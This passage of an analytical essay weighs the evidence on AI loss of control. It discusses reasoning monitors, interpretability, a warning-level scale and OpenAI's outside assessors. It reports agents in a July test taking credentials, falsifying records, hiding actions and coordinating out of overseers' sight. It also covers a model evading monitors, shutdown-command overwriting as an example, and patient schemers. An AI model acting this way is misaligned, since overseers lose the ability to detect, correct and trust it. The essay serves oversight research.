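Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and developers use software to search it for signs of misconduct. That reasoning has been very revealing so far. The July agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the agent that prepared to copy email called the recipient "attacker".

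Every other reassuring result is weaker evidence when this text is harder to read. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's agents are plotting something, and a year of monitoring finds no plot. If the monitors would have caught 80% of plots, the probability falls to about 2%. If they would have caught only 20%, it falls to about 8%. A loss of readability would therefore make a clean record much weaker evidence that agents weren't plotting, though it wouldn't show that they were.

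Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it, because training can teach a model to leave out incriminating remarks and a more capable model may need to write less down to solve the same problem. METR found in the spring that the best models still had to write out their reasoning on hard problems, which is encouraging but more than six months old. OpenAI's more recent tests of its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are worrying because the model was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

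Outsiders can seldom check a model's written reasoning, because they need special permission to see the unedited text. An alternative is interpretability research, which looks for a model's concepts and aims in its internal calculations. This is difficult because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. As a result, nobody can find a hidden aim by inspecting neurons one at a time. If interpretability tools and written reasoning gave matching results about deliberately planted aims across many models, finding no hidden aim with either method would be fairly strong evidence that a model had none. Written reasoning is currently easier to use than interpretability tools, but it could also more easily become unavailable.

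### Warning levels

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they try to tell whether a rival is preparing an attack. They use a method called indications and warning, in which they decide in advance which signs would precede the attack and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied this method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, follow-up interviews, and two simulated crises.

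They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that could in theory signal a coming loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, self-preservation is an indicator, and a model overwriting a shutdown command is an indication of it. Their other indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift in a model's behaviour. They grade the situation by where the indications appear and how serious they are.

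| Level | What observers see |
|---:|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
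| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm is large and hard to contain |

The July attack is hard to place on this scale because the agents were taking a test, not working for customers. They acquired credentials and computers, falsified records and coordinated out of their overseers' sight, which matches at least three indicators. They also concealed some of what they did and caused measurable harm. Someone who considers any one of the Level 4 conditions sufficient would put 2026 at Level 4, but someone who requires widespread incidents in real use would choose a lower level.

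The method makes people commit to the indicators before they know what will happen, so they can't reinterpret each incident afterwards to suit their views. Its weakness for forecasting is that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already found signs of all seven indicators by February, so the mere presence of one can no longer distinguish a world heading for a takeover from one that isn't. A change in frequency or severity, or a combination nobody has seen before, can still distinguish them. The levels also have no probabilities or dates attached, so a move from Level 3 to Level 4 doesn't show how close Level 5 is.

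The scale is most useful if loss of control emerges gradually, as its creators expect. A treacherous turn could skip most of the levels, since a model waiting for its chance would produce few incidents until it acted.

One of them, Verma, now thinks people may miss the signs altogether. On 3 December, she argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that AI companies had quickly locked down their systems after the summer's escapes, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hadn't kept pace with what AI can do. The 54 days OpenAI took to understand the first escape support her argument, as does the share of its internal traffic that monitoring didn't cover. The September case, which software flagged within 15 minutes, is evidence against it, as is the UK Institute's August evaluation, in which staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour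 of noticing unusual data transfers. Detection does seem faster than it was in May, but only tests with planted breaches could show whether it has improved as fast as the agents have.

### What the assessors at OpenAI could reveal

Some of the missing evidence may arrive within months. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work with its internal models and systems. Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access isn't comparable to that.

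Apollo Research has the broadest task of the four. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will test:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
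4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The weight of the third claim depends on the last, because a clean record of internal use proves little if monitors would miss subversive reasoning. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. If its four months began with the announcement, they end in March 2027, when Amodei's window begins.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, along with records of the model's work and of what the monitors flagged. The run is a good place to look because the probing that preceded the July attack became more common during such a run. However, the study covers only one run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment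 and wanted to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. A second METR study, of the monitoring system, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure what they should. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, unedited reasoning and many records from past runs. They aren't taking payment from OpenAI. But they can't publish results about internal-only models, and an internal research model was the main driver of the July attack. The public may therefore learn less about the kind of model most relevant to this question than about other models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up with broader access in early 2027.

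Goodfire, which works on interpretability, will monitor training runs by examining models' internals. Its results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The monitoring could still produce the most useful evidence on hidden aims, because it doesn't rely on what a model writes.

Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over what the assessors see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each team's members and can choose which employees they talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody gets access to the company's internal Slack, where assessors could read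 what employees tell one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are valuable, but a refusal would be ambiguous, because the company might be hiding a problem or protecting a trade secret.

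The restrictions weaken a favourable report as evidence much more than an unfavourable one. Suppose there is an even chance that a serious problem exists. If assessors would find it 60% of the time, and 70% of such findings would appear in the public report, then a clean report lowers the probability of a problem only from 50% to about 37%. If both rates were 90%, it would fall to about 16%. An unfavourable report would be credible in either case, since OpenAI has no reason to help its assessors invent a problem.

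The timing of safety assessments also matters. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is sensible when a report would reveal an open security hole to attackers, but the published report may then describe a system that no longer exists. The summary that METR and Redwood published on 22 October described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. The UK AI Security Institute's time for testing models before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. A clean result from five days of testing deserves less weight than one from five weeks.

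OpenAI could make all this evidence easier to use by committing in advance to how it would respond. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is still working towards a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation. Such a document would be most useful to forecasters if it stated beforehand which finding would stop the run.

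### What silence would mean

If the assessors find nothing and 2027 passes without incident, those results would do little to rule out a treacherous turn. For example, if the chance that current models are schemers waiting for good odds of success starts at 10%, and 99% of such schemers would have done nothing that year, a year without incident lowers the probability only to 9.9%.

Schemers might not be that patient or competent. A schemer with judgement as poor as METR found in Anthropic's models in the spring should sometimes act too early, and so might one that expects its developer to replace it. If half of all schemers would have exposed themselves within the year, a year in which none did lowers the 10% to about 5%. The absence of incidents is therefore some evidence that today's models aren't scheming, but it becomes less reassuring as models get better at judging their chances of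 success.

A quiet year would become informative again once agents could probably succeed. If a schemer had good odds of success for a whole year and only a 20% chance of holding back anyway, a quiet year would lower the probability of scheming from 10% to about 2%. Nobody should want to rely on that evidence, because getting it requires giving a possible schemer a real opportunity.

If well-monitored agents did thousands of hard tasks without cheating, that would be good evidence that training had become better at preventing cheating, because models that only pursue high scores have no reason to delay it. This would lower the risk in Amodei's scenario, which assumes agents about as misaligned as those of July.

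A lack of disclosed incidents is weaker evidence than a lack of actual incidents, because disclosure can lag by months. An OpenAI agent reached the Australian Medicare portal in June, for example, but the public didn't learn of it until late September. A month without disclosures may only mean that nobody has found or announced that month's incidents yet.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what a model could get away with, whatever it chooses to do. When David Rein played a malicious Claude inside Anthropic, he didn't have to wait for good odds, and his results didn't depend on whether the real Claude was loyal. METR intends to assess the companies' internal models periodically. If people playing Rein's role succeeded less often each time, even with help from the newest models, a patient schemer's opportunity would be getting further away. If they began to survive active investigations,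 that opportunity would be getting closer, however well the models were behaving.
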